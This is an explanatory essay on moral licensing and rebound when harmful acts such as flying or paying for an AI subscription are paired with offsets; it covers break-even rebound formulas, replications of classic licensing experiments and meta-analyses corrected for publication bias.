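# Moral licensing and rebound effects when harmful acts are paired with offsets

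## What moral licensing, offsets and rebound are

A traveller who buys a carbon credit along with a plane ticket pairs a harmful act with a good one meant to make up for it. The flight emits carbon dioxide, and the credit pays somebody else to remove or avoid about the same amount. Some AI users do something similar. Ladish (2023), in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, expected to spend $480 over two years on the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot and announced gifts of $240 each to GovAI and MIRI, which research the risks of advanced AI. People make such gifts because they worry that subscription money contributes to AI acceleration, meaning work, money or customers that make more capable AI systems arrive sooner. A gift to organisations that try to reduce the risks of advanced AI is called a safety donation.

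An offset could lead people to do more of the harm it is meant to offset. One way this could happen is through moral licensing, psychologists' term for acting less morally after a good deed than one would have without it. For example, a traveller might fly more often because buying offset credits has eased their conscience. Whether the credits can morally cancel the wrong of flying is a separate question, and what follows does not depend on the answer.

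### The basic terms

An offset is a good act or payment meant to cancel a specific harm. Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, adds that the good act must be one the person would not have done anyway. Suppose someone works late, misses a friend's game after promising to come, and takes the friend out to dinner to make up for it. If the dinner was already planned, it offsets nothing. Askell compares three outcomes: going to the game, missing it and paying for dinner, and missing it with no dinner. The offset's effect on behaviour depends on which of these would have happened if nobody had thought of dinner. Someone who would have missed the game anyway makes things better by paying for dinner, but someone who stays at work only because dinner will make up for it breaks a promise they would otherwise have kept.

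Rebound is the percentage by which an offset increases the harmful activity. If someone would have taken ten flights but takes eleven because of the credits, the rebound is 10%. Backfire is a rebound so large that total harm is greater than it would have been without the offset.

Moral licensing is related to two other effects, moral consistency and moral cleansing. Moral consistency is the opposite of licensing, in that a good deed makes further good deeds more likely. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, cite an old experiment in which people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more willing to give blood themselves than people who had not been asked to help. Moral cleansing is doing good after harm to restore one's self-image.

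Telling licensing from cleansing requires a control group, whose members go through the same experiment without the good deed and so show what people would have done anyway. *Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes two studies by Jordan, Mullen and Murnighan that show why. In the first, participants recalled acting morally, acting immorally or something neutral, then rated how likely they were to give to charity, donate blood or volunteer. Compared with the neutral group, those who recalled acting morally reported weaker intentions, which is licensing, and those who recalled acting immorally reported stronger ones, which is cleansing. The second study had no neutral group. Participants who recalled acting morally cheated more on a maths task than those who recalled acting immorally, but that difference could come from licensing in the first group, cleansing in the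 second, or both.

Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, found that many studies lacked a neutral condition and called these "donut" designs because the middle was missing. Their definition of licensing therefore requires a comparison with a neutral baseline. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, adopted this definition to select experiments to repeat.

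Effect size and publication bias come up throughout this literature. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. For example, if the control group gives $5 on average with a standard deviation of $2, and people who have just recalled a good deed give $4.50, the effect size is 0.25. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when journals publish positive results more often than null ones, which makes the average published effect larger than the true one.

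### How an offset could increase harm

The oldest explanation of licensing is moral credits, the idea that good deeds build up a balance that later bad deeds draw down. After doing something good, a person feels more moral than they need to feel to be comfortable, so they can lapse and still be comfortable. Merritt and colleagues infer that the person knows the lapse is wrong and rates it as badly as anyone else would. The person feels worse about themselves afterwards because the lapse has used up some of the balance, and a given good deed covers only a limited amount of bad behaviour. The balance can also cover unrelated behaviour. Buying carbon credits could license an extra flight, but also a smaller gift to charity or a dishonest expenses claim, so the harm may grow in areas unrelated to carbon.

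With moral credentials, by contrast, a good record makes a later ambiguous act look innocent. The classic hiring experiments fit this account, since people who had just picked a Black candidate for one job were more willing to describe another job as better suited to a White person. In such cases people do not feel they are getting away with anything, because they do not think they are doing wrong. A credential also does not run out, so it can cover any number of later acts, as long as each has a possible innocent explanation. But it applies to a narrower range of acts, since a record of fairness towards minorities can make a doubtful hiring decision look innocent but cannot do the same for a theft.

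Some evidence suggests that these are two separate routes. In a study by Effron and Monin, summarised by Merritt and colleagues, participants read about an executive who promoted five White employees and passed over two Black ones. In some versions he said the decision was based on competence, and in others he remarked that African-Americans make poor managers. Participants who knew he had behaved admirably before condemned him less, unless he made the blatant remark and his earlier good work had been for minority recruitment. In that case he looked like a hypocrite and his record did not help him. When his conduct was ambiguous and his good record was in the same domain, participants excused him because they no longer thought he had discriminated. When his record was in a different domain, they still thought he had done wrong but excused him anyway. These participants were judging somebody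 else, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people license themselves.

An offset opens a further route which needs neither a balance nor a record. If the traveller believes that the credit has cancelled the emissions, there is nothing left to feel guilty about, and guilt was one of the things that kept them from flying more. Dütschke, Frondel and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Licensing*, offer this as a plausible reading of carbon offsets: for a modest price, customers can relieve their guilt about emissions and carry on, or do more. The belief concerns the state of the world and not the buyer's character. It should therefore affect only the harm that the buyer has offset. A traveller who thinks that their flights are now harmless has no new reason to eat more beef or to cheat at cards. And the effect should disappear if the traveller learns that the credit was worthless, whereas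 on the credits account a sincere attempt to do good might still count for something. (A household that simply weighs comfort against damage would respond in the same direction without feeling guilt at any point.)

These accounts can all operate at once, but they do not fit every offset equally well. Buying a carbon credit comes close to admitting that the flight does harm, which leaves little ambiguity for moral credentials to resolve in the buyer's favour. Where informed people disagree about whether an activity is harmful, as they do about working for an AI company, a record of good deeds can do more to make the activity seem acceptable. No experiment cited here tested that difference on offsets.

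### Good deed first, harm first, or both together

In the standard moral licensing experiment, the good deed comes first, so it can affect what the participant does later. Offsets are often bought after the harm. If someone flies in May and buys credits in June out of remorse, the purchase is moral cleansing. It cannot have caused the May flight, but it may affect whether they fly in July. If the traveller already intended to buy credits before boarding in May, that intention may have influenced the decision to fly.

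People seem to use good deeds they have not yet done to justify worse behaviour now. Khan and Dhar offered participants a chocolate-chip cookie or a low-fat yoghurt, and more of them took the cookie when they expected to face the same choice a week later. According to Merritt and colleagues, expecting a second choice reduced guilt about the first. In their review *When Virtue Leads to Villainy*, Effron and Conway (2015) concluded that planning to do good is enough to license worse behaviour, and that people who need a licence sometimes create one. In one experiment, participants knew that a day later they would have to choose between a White and a Black job applicant. When the White applicant was better qualified, they described more of a set of ambiguous incidents as racist, presumably to show that they were sensitive to racism before making a choice that might look bad.

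When an airline sells carbon credits on the same page as the ticket, the buyer decides on the flight and the credit together. Ladish likewise set the donation and the subscription spending in a single plan. In such cases, the order of events can't be used to infer cause. If people who buy carbon credits fly more than people who do not, the credits may have licensed the extra flights, or frequent flyers may have more to feel guilty about and so buy more credits. The rebound can be measured only by comparing people who had the chance to offset with similar people who did not, ideally with random assignment to the two groups.

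### When a good deed licenses and when it binds

The rebound could also be negative. A traveller who buys a credit may come to think of themselves as someone who cares about the climate, and take the train next time. To work out when to expect this and when to expect licensing, Mullen and Monin organised the evidence under five themes: how abstractly people think of the good deed, whether they treat it as progress or as commitment, how far they identify with the goal, whether they reflect on their values, and how ambiguous the second act is. Dütschke and colleagues illustrate the difference between progress and commitment with a salad. A diner who takes the salad as a sign that they lead a healthy life will probably skip dessert, while one who thinks of it as getting their vitamins may feel free to order dessert.

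In *When Does Feeling Moral Actually Make You a Better Person?* (2012), Conway and Peetz found that people who recalled recent, concrete moral or immoral acts compensated for them, while those who recalled distant acts, which people think of more abstractly, acted consistently with them. In *Rules or Consequences?* (2013), Cornelissen and colleagues reported that thinking in terms of outcomes favours balancing good against bad, while thinking in terms of rules favours consistency. Commitment to the goal may also matter. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which Democrats divided money between an organisation serving a White community and one serving a Black community. After a chance to endorse Barack Obama, those who scored higher on a measure of prejudice shifted money towards the White organisation. Those who scored lower shifted money the other way, but that shift was only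 marginally significant.

A carbon credit falls near the licensing end of most of these scales. It is recent, concrete and measured in tonnes, and it is meant to balance outcomes. It is also usually cheap, and Ferguson and colleagues note that, on some theories, people learn enough about themselves to stay consistent only when a good deed requires sacrifice. A donation equal to the whole price of a subscription looks more like commitment. These are inferences from experiments on other kinds of good deed, and those experiments are not very solid. Mullen and Monin found almost no study in which one condition produced significant consistency and another produced significant balancing, which a convincing demonstration would need.

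### How large a rebound has to be before it backfires

An offset can cause some rebound and still reduce total harm, so the size of the rebound matters as much as whether it occurs. Let H be the harm a person would do with no offset available, r the rebound, and q the quality of the offset, which is the share of the harm it cancels, from 0 to 1.

Suppose first that the offset grows with the activity, as when a traveller buys a credit for every flight including the extra ones. The activity rises from H to H(1 + r), the credits cancel a share q of all of it, and the net harm is

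H(1 + r)(1 − q).

The offset backfires if this exceeds H, that is, if (1 + r)(1 − q) > 1. Dividing by (1 − q) and subtracting 1 from both sides gives the break-even condition:

r > q/(1 − q).

Now suppose that the offset is a fixed sum that cancels a share q of the original harm. This happens when someone makes one donation to offset a planned amount of spending, then spends more without donating more. The net harm is H(1 + r) − qH, and the offset backfires if r > q.

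| Offset quality | Break-even rebound, offset grows with activity | Break-even rebound, fixed sum | Net harm after a 10% rebound, growing / fixed (no offset = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.05 | 5.3% | 5% | 104.5 / 105 |
| q = 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 55 / 60 |

A small rebound makes offsetting worse for the climate than not offsetting only when the credits cancel very little of the emissions they should. If credits cancel half, a traveller who offsets every flight would have to more than double their flying to leave the climate worse off. If they cancel a twentieth, one extra flight for every nineteen erases the benefit.

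A field study in Memphis, Tennessee, looked at households that could buy blocks of electricity from renewable sources. Dütschke and colleagues report that households that bought the minimum of one block went on to use 2.5% more electricity, while those that bought more did not change their use. If a block offsets a fixed amount of harm, buying one would have backfired only if that amount was less than 2.5% of the household's original harm. The block offset more than that, so the programme kept a net environmental benefit.

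Energy economists usually define rebound as the share of the expected saving that fails to appear. Dütschke and colleagues cite estimates of 40 to 70% for German drivers who switch to more efficient cars, which does not mean that they drove 40 to 70% further. In the notation above, for an offset that grows with the activity, this share is r(1 − q)/q, and backfire begins when it passes 100%. A 10% increase in flying is therefore a rebound of 10% if q is 0.5 and of 190% if q is 0.05. Rebound from efficiency and rebound from offsets also have different causes. An efficient car makes each kilometre cheaper, which is reason enough to drive more, whereas an offset normally adds to the cost of the activity.

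The real quality of an offset determines how much harm remains, but where removed guilt drives the rebound, how much more buyers do depends on how good they believe the offset is. A traveller who thinks a credit cancels all of a flight's emissions, when it cancels only a twentieth, may feel free to fly more even though almost all of the harm remains.

The condition also covers only the activity that the buyer paid to offset. If moral credits are involved, some of the extra harm will come from other activities, and it must be added to the net harm in the formulas above. Even a perfect carbon credit could then do damage overall if the traveller gave less to charity or kept fewer promises, and a researcher who counted only flights would miss it.

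## Three founding experiments and what happened when they were repeated

Three papers, published in 2001, 2009 and 2010, are among the best-known sources for the idea that good deeds license bad ones. In the first, participants had a chance to show that they were not prejudiced. In the second, they wrote about their good qualities, and in the third, they bought environmentally friendly products. Each time, the researchers looked for worse behaviour soon afterwards. The experiments tested whether doing or recalling something good loosens people's standards at all. They did not measure a rebound, because no participant could pay to cancel a particular harm. Other teams later repeated the experiments with larger samples and mostly did not find the effect.

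### Showing that one is not prejudiced

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) describes three experiments with Princeton students. In the first, 200 students filled in a questionnaire on campus. One group judged whether five statements about "most women" were right or wrong, such as that most women are not really smart. Another group judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a third group saw no statements. Everyone then imagined managing a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for men.

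Students in the "most women" group rejected 4.15 of the five statements on average, against 2.49 in the "some women" group. This gave them more reason to feel sure that they were not sexist, and the men in the group leaned further towards hiring a man. These men averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men in the "some women" group and 4.6 for men who saw no statements. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups, which Monin and Miller had not predicted. They suggested that the statements had insulted the women instead of reassuring them. To check whether simply reading blatant sexism had influenced the men, they had another 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without agreeing or disagreeing. These men did not lean further towards hiring a man.

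In the second experiment, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant had the best grades and a degree from a prestigious university, and about 83% of the students chose that person. This star applicant was a White man, a White woman or a Black man, depending on the student's group, and the other four were always White men. The students then answered either the cement question or a similar one about race. In the race version, they imagined being the police chief of a small White town where a Black officer had quit over his colleagues' hostility, and rated whether a vacancy suited one ethnicity better. Higher ratings favored a man or a White officer. Students who had seen a female or Black star averaged 4.8, compared with 4.4 for those who had seen a White male star. The effect size was 0.44, and this time women showed the effect as much as men did.

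The third experiment tested whether a credential works only when the observer knows about it. Some students made their first choice for one experimenter and then answered the police question for another, who did not know their choice. They leaned towards a White officer about as much (4.8) as students who did both tasks for the same experimenter (4.9), and more than the control group (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials reassure people about themselves and not only about how others see them. The evidence is weak because the experiment had only 30 students, about ten in each group.

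Picking the best-qualified applicant requires no sacrifice and reveals little about a person's attitudes, but Monin and Miller pointed out that students acted as if they had proved something by it. If offsets work the same way, a cheap credit that cancels almost none of a flight's emissions could license as much extra flying as a good one. But the students did not know that a second question was coming, so they could not have chosen the Black applicant to make up for anything, whereas someone who buys a carbon credit has a specific harm in mind. The effect was also small, about half a point on a rating scale for an imaginary job.

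Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the first experiment at many sites as part of *Many Labs 3*. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect size in this replication was 0.14 and was similar for men and women. In the original it was 0.87 for men and 0.10 for women. If we picked one person at random from each group and answers were normally distributed, an effect size of 0.87 would mean that the person with the stronger credential showed the stronger preference for a man about 73% of the time. With an effect size of 0.14, this falls to about 54%, compared with 50% by chance. A study would need about 800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the original had 30 men in its "most women" group.

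The figure of 0.87 was also a generous estimate of the original effect, because it compares the "most women" group with men who had just accepted about half of a list of sexist statements and may have been holding back to make up for it. When the comparison is with men who saw no statements, the effect is about 0.6.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the second experiment as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the design and analysis before anyone collects data. This guards against publication bias because acceptance does not depend on the results. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews such studies, accepted the protocol in June 2023 (Chambers, 2023, *Revisiting moral licensing*) and the finished study in April 2024 (Chambers, 2024, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*). The final sample was 932 Americans, who took part online. Xiao and colleagues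 also added two conditions in which the credential and the later question did not match. Some participants chose a Black applicant and then answered the question about gender, and others chose a woman and then answered the question about race.

The table gives the average answers on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no preference. It leaves out the few participants who preferred a woman or a Black officer.

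| Star applicant in the first task | Preference for a White police officer | Preference for a man in the cement job |
|---|---|---|
| White man (control) | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| Black man | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| White woman | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Choosing a Black applicant made almost no difference to either answer. Choosing a woman made participants less inclined to prefer a man for the cement job, which is moral consistency. With everyone included, as in the original analysis, the effect size was 0.08 for race (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.30) and −0.38 for gender (−0.61 to −0.14). The confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, so an effect as small as the one in *Many Labs 3* is compatible with the result for race but not the one for gender. The two replications used the same cement question, so the difference between them may come from how participants earned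 their credentials.

Summaries of this evidence differ. Donnelly counted *Many Labs 3* as a successful replication with a smaller effect. FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the study by Xiao and colleagues and records it as a failed replication.

Americans may have become less prejudiced since 2001, which would leave less prejudice for a credential to release. Xiao and colleagues doubted this explanation because their control group preferred men and White officers more strongly than the earlier control groups had. They found it more plausible that the results differed because their participants were online, with nobody watching them. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2023) found larger effects in experiments where participants were observed. But a lack of observers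 would at most weaken the effect in both scenarios, so it does not easily explain why the effect vanished for race and reversed for gender.

Štěpán Bahník, who reviewed the study, suggested that the meaning of the first choice has changed. Students in 2001 may have felt they were picking the best applicant despite her sex, while participants today may feel they are picking her because of it. Some of the data fit this, since 86% of participants chose the star applicant when she was a woman, compared with 75% when he was a White man. Someone who worries about having favoured a woman might then insist that sex should not matter for the next job. If Bahník is right, a good deed can stop licensing when people start to see it differently. The same could happen to carbon credits if buyers began to see them as an excuse.

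Another reviewer, Ethan Meyers, questioned whether the original experiment tested credentials. In theory, a credential makes a doubtful act look more innocent, but Monin and Miller measured only whether people were more willing to express a preference. Xiao and colleagues therefore added questions about how participants saw the choices. Participants thought that someone who hired the Black star was less likely to be racist than someone who hired one of the other applicants. But they answered at the end, when the researchers had prompted them to think about it, so they may not have drawn any conclusion about themselves while choosing.

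### Writing about one's good qualities

In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) tried to make people feel more or less moral without having them do anything good. Participants copied nine words and used them in a short story about themselves. One group had positive words such as "caring" and "compassionate", another had negative words and a control group had neutral ones. Participants could then pledge a small sum to a charity of their choice. In another experiment, they instead imagined managing a factory and chose how often to run its costly pollution filters, which the owners had agreed with other manufacturers to run 60% of the time.

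People who wrote about their good qualities pledged less and ran the filters less. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014) gives effect sizes, compared with the neutral groups, of 0.62 for donations and 0.59 for filters. But each group had only 14 to 17 people, and the confidence intervals ran from about −0.1 to 1.3, so neither experiment could rule out that writing about good qualities has no effect.

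Blanken and colleagues first repeated the donation experiment with 105 students at a Dutch university, and then the filter experiment with 150. They used translations of the original materials and samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the original effects. The groups did not differ significantly in either experiment. Both experiments were done in a laboratory with pen and paper, and students in the first knew that the experimenter would later email them about their pledge. Online anonymity is therefore unlikely to explain the failures to replicate.

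In the third replication, 940 Americans recruited online completed both tasks. Ten of them would win a $10 bonus, and everyone said how much of it they would give away if they won. Participants who wrote about their good qualities offered about as much as those who wrote with neutral words, while those who wrote about their bad qualities offered more than either group. This is moral cleansing without licensing, a distinction Blanken and colleagues could not have made without the neutral group. The groups did not differ in how often they ran the filters.

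In each replication, between 44% and 56% of participants did not follow the instructions. They wrote about someone else or used the words to describe what they were not, which would hardly have reminded them of their own virtues. In the two laboratory studies, however, Blanken and colleagues found no licensing even among students who did write about their own good qualities. They concluded only that the writing task was unlikely to produce licensing, not that licensing does not exist. Combining their three studies with the two originals gave an effect size of 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

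Of these experiments, the filter task comes closest to a measurable environmental harm, so it gives a rough idea of how large a rebound such effect sizes would imply. In the third replication, participants left the filters off an average of about 37% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 16.5 percentage points. If pollution rises in proportion to the time the filters are off, an effect size of 0.59 would increase pollution by about 26%, and an effect size of 0.07 would increase it by about 3%. If an offset that grew with the activity caused these rebounds, it would backfire only if it cancelled less than about 21% of the harm in the first case, or 3% in the second. At the top of the confidence interval, the rebound would be about 16%, and the offset would have to cancel about 13% of the harm to break even.

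These figures come from an imaginary factory and from people who had not bought an offset. Writing that she is kind does nothing about pollution, so a participant has no reason to think that leaving the filters off is now harmless. The experiment could therefore show the effect of moral credits, but not the effect of removing guilt by cancelling the harm. The donation task is less relevant to offsets, because giving less to charity means doing less good, not more of a particular harm.

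### Buying green products

In the third case, *Do green products make us better people?* (Mazar and Zhong, 2010) compared people who only saw green products with people who bought them. Those who had only seen green products behaved more generously than those who had only seen conventional ones. But those who had bought green products behaved less generously than buyers of conventional products, and were more likely to cheat and steal. Mazar and Zhong thought that seeing green products reminded people of their values, whereas buying them gave people licence to behave worse.

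If this carried over to offsets, airline customers would behave slightly better after seeing carbon credits displayed, and the harm would begin only when they bought one. That would also support the worry that buying an offset can do damage in unrelated areas.

In *Green consumption does not make people cheat*, Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová (2019) tested the finding about cheating in three experiments with 1,274 participants in total. One followed the original closely, and the other two tested the same idea with different procedures. Participants bought goods in either a green or a conventional store and then did a task in which they could cheat for money. Buyers of green products did not cheat more in any of the experiments. The tasks differed between experiments, so a flaw in one way of measuring dishonesty could not account for all three results. According to the preprint, the researchers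 had preregistered two of the three experiments, recording their plans in advance.

This is good evidence against the claim that buying green products makes people dishonest. It does not show whether buying them makes people less generous, because Urban and colleagues measured only cheating. They concluded that policies to encourage green behaviour are less likely to cause harm in unrelated areas than people had thought. The result should lower our estimate of how much bad behaviour offsets cause outside the activity being offset, but it is not evidence about whether someone who buys a carbon credit flies more.

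A green product also differs from an offset. Buying recycled paper instead of ordinary paper reduces the damage from that purchase, while an offset is meant to cancel damage done elsewhere. The participants also did not choose whether to shop green, because the researchers assigned them to a store. People may infer less about their own character from a purchase that someone else arranged. Someone who chooses to buy a carbon credit could therefore feel more virtuous, or more committed to the climate.

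The same researchers later tested whether a good environmental deed licenses worse environmental behaviour. In *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain*, Urban, Braun Kohlová and Bahník (2020) had people recall things they had done for the environment, to see whether this would make them less willing to do more. The experiment, run online with 1,765 participants, was a preregistered replication of a more recent study, and it found no licensing. It is closer to the case of offsets than a test of cheating is, because a traveller who buys credits and then flies more also stays within one domain. But the participants recalled general good behaviour, and had no reason to believe it had cancelled any particular harm they were about to do.

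## What the whole body of licensing experiments shows

The founding experiments are only a few of more than a hundred, and a few experiments can fail to replicate because of bad luck or changed attitudes. Researchers have therefore also studied licensing experiments as a group. Most used meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. One team instead picked experiments at random and reran them. As methods improved, the estimated average effect fell from about 0.3 standard deviations to near zero, though it may be larger under particular conditions.

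### The first averages

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 comparisons, with 7,397 participants in total, between a control group and people who had done, recalled or planned something good. The average effect size was 0.31, which means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the good-deed group would behave worse about 59% of the time.

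Results varied widely around this average. Twenty of the comparisons came from unpublished experiments by the same team, with effect sizes from −0.67 (consistency) to 0.86 (licensing). Four experiments by Cascio and Plant are relevant to offsets because the good deed was only a promise. Participants first had a chance to say they would skip a meal for a Red Cross fundraiser or give blood, and they then gave more prejudiced answers than the control group. The effect sizes ranged from 0.54 to 1.26, but each experiment had fewer than 90 participants.

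Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing*, excluded experiments on planned good deeds, which they considered a separate phenomenon. They still found almost the same average, 0.32 across 106 effects.

Both averages depend on which experiments they include. When researchers had predicted licensing in one condition and none in another, Blanken and colleagues usually included only the first. For example, they used Conway and Peetz's participants who recalled a recent good deed and left out those who recalled a distant one. Ferguson and colleagues object that no accepted theory specifies when a good deed should lead to licensing and when it should lead to consistency, so a researcher's prediction is a poor reason to exclude a result. The meta-analyses also left out "foot-in-the-door" experiments such as the blood-drive study, in which a small request comes before a larger one.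 These experiments usually find that people act consistently. The figure of 0.31 therefore measures the effect only where researchers expected licensing, and nobody knows whether buying an offset is such a case.

### Two corrections for publication bias

Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests publication bias. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch were less worried, calculating that it would take 4,531 unpublished null results to make their average effect non-significant. But this calculation assumes that the effects in unpublished studies average zero. If licensing did not exist and journals mainly published the studies that happened to find it, the effects in unpublished studies would average less than zero, and far fewer of these studies would make the overall average non-significant.

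Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed the data from both meta-analyses, first correcting errors. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered one of Mazar and Zhong's results twice, as 3.2 and 3.5 instead of about 0.5, because the original article had mislabelled its standard errors as standard deviations. Both meta-analyses had also recorded the three failed replications of Sachdeva's writing task with the wrong sign, so two laboratory results that slightly favoured consistency counted as licensing. After Kuper and Bott made these corrections and merged results from the same participants, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

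Kuper and Bott then corrected for publication bias in two ways. The first, called PET-PEESE, uses the relation between a study's number of participants and its effect size. Without publication bias, the results of small studies should vary more than those of large ones but have the same average. If journals turn down small studies with small effects, the published small studies will show larger effects on average than the large ones. Two experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore illustrate the pattern. Both tested whether advisers who disclose a conflict of interest then give worse advice. The effect size was 0.58 in the experiment with 43 participants and −0.15 in the one with 348.

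To measure this pattern, Kuper and Bott fitted a line through all the results:

d = b₀ + b₁ × SE.

Here SE is the standard error, a measure of imprecision that shrinks as a study grows. The intercept b₀ is the effect we would expect from a study so large that its standard error was zero. The slope b₁ was 1.36 and the intercept −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16. A study with 40 people per group has a standard error of about 0.22, so the line predicts an effect of 0.25. For a study with 485 people per group, it predicts 0.04. (PET-PEESE has a second step, which replaces the standard error with its square, but only if the intercept differs significantly from zero.)

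The second correction, a three-parameter selection model, jointly estimates the average effect, the variation between studies and the chance that a non-significant result gets published. It gave an effect size of 0.18, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

The two methods give different results partly because they rely on different signs of bias. PET-PEESE treats any link between small samples and large effects as bias. That would be a mistake if researchers had correctly predicted where licensing would be strong and run smaller studies there. Kuper and Bott thought this unlikely, since little is known about when licensing occurs. The link also remained after they accounted for world region and type of control group. But PET-PEESE can underestimate a real effect, especially if researchers adjusted their analyses until they got a significant result.

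The selection model's estimate depends on the assumed threshold for publication. Kuper and Bott first used the standard threshold, a two-tailed p-value of 0.05. But licensing researchers have sometimes used one-tailed tests or counted p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 as support. The model counts these published results as failures, so it underestimates publication bias and corrects too little for it. With looser thresholds, the estimated effect dropped to about 0.05 or lower. Kuper and Bott had not planned this check in advance.

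The estimate of 0.18 may also be too high because some experiments measured several outcomes. Mazar and Zhong, for example, measured both lying and stealing. A journal may accept such a study because one outcome was significant, but the meta-analysis averages both, which hides the selection. In Kuper and Bott's simulations, this inflated the corrected estimate by more than 0.10 in the most extreme case.

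The methods differed most for North American experiments, where PET-PEESE gave −0.13 and the selection model gave 0.31. For European experiments, they gave 0.10 and 0.11. For the whole dataset, both confidence intervals include every value between 0.06 and 0.16. The average effect is therefore probably well below the original estimate of 0.31, but we cannot determine from the corrections alone whether it is zero.

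Even modest differences in effect size greatly change how many people an experiment needs. The next table shows how many people a study needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a two-tailed test, and its chance of detecting the effect with only 40 per group, roughly the average in the first meta-analysis. The last two columns apply the effect sizes to the imaginary factory in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, using the same assumptions as before.

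| Effect size | People needed per group | Chance of detection with 40 per group | Extra pollution in the factory task | Offset quality needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (before correction) | 165 | 28% | 14% | 12% |
| 0.18 (selection model) | 485 | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| 0.05 (selection model, looser threshold) | 6,280 | 6% | 2% | 2% |

Kuper and Bott give a lower sample size for detecting an effect of 0.18, 766 people in total, because they assume a one-tailed test. Such a test can detect licensing but not consistency, which is a drawback when both are plausible.

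The typical licensing experiment was far too small to detect the typical licensing effect. When a small study finds a significant effect, its estimate must be large, whatever the true effect is. With 40 people per group, the estimate has to reach a Cohen's d of about 0.45 to be significant.

### Repeating a random sample of experiments

Donnelly and her colleagues collected new results, whereas statistical corrections can only rework existing ones. They started from 224 articles that either appeared in or cited earlier reviews of licensing. Two people read each article and kept experiments that tried to induce licensing and could be run online. This left about 110 studies from 53 papers. The team then chose papers at random and, where a paper had several suitable studies, chose one of them at random. Random selection matters because researchers who pick their own targets tend to choose famous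 experiments or ones they already doubt.

Twenty-two doctoral students each repeated one study, with a second student checking the work. They preregistered their methods and aimed for samples 2.5 times the size of the originals. For some studies, the prediction was licensing under one condition and something else under another, and Donnelly's team counted each of these studies as two findings. They excluded one study because the meaning of its materials had changed over time, which left 25 findings.

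| Result | Original studies | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 72% |

Licensing appeared in two of the 25 repetitions (8%), and one of those findings was only marginally significant. If good deeds had no effect in any of the studies, a 5% significance threshold would still produce, on average, about 0.6 false findings of licensing and 0.6 of consistency. The evidence for licensing is therefore close to what chance alone would produce. The five findings of consistency are harder to attribute to chance.

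The larger samples still could not rule out small effects. If an original study had 40 people per group and its repetition therefore had 100, the repetition would have about a 59% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 and a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.18. Across 25 findings, we would expect about 15 successes if the effect were 0.31 and about 6 if it were 0.18. The actual samples varied, but at most two repetitions succeeded, which suggests that the average effect in these studies was below 0.18.

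Donnelly also calculated that the median original study had a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, but only an 11% chance of detecting one as large as in the repetition. If the repetitions are closer to the truth, very few of the original studies should have detected licensing, yet nearly three quarters reported it. Publication bias and flexible analysis could both produce such a gap.

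The audit left out every experiment that had to be run in person, so it may have missed the settings where licensing is strongest. The methods ranged from praying to endorsing Obama to looking at a green advertisement, and the outcomes ranged from donations to luxury purchases, so a low overall success rate might hide a few real effects. Donnelly presented the results as slides in 2024, and no full paper seems to have followed. The slides give less detail on individual studies than an article would, and the audit has not had the scrutiny that Xiao's registered report received.

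### Doing more harm or doing less good

Some experiments measured worse behaviour as more of something bad, such as cheating, and others as less of something good, such as giving. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 effects from experiments with 31,242 participants, including studies in which researchers had not predicted licensing. A good deed reliably led to licensing only when the later behaviour was negative, with an effect size of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.44). It reliably led to consistency only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests to help others, where the effect size was −0.44.

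Donnelly's results fit this pattern. The clearer of the two licensing findings concerned dishonest reporting of income, and the marginal one concerned immoral actions. All five consistency findings concerned charitable giving or environmental behaviour. But several findings of neither effect also concerned bad behaviour, including bias in hiring, so licensing does not reliably occur when the outcome measured is bad behaviour.

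This is a reason to take the rebound from offsets seriously even though the overall average effect is small. Ferguson and colleagues found licensing for harmful acts, and flying more is a harmful act. The risk that buying a credit makes someone give less to charity looks smaller. However, people generally condemn most of the negative acts in such experiments, such as cheating or discrimination. Many travellers do not condemn flying, and those who see nothing wrong with it need no licence to fly more.

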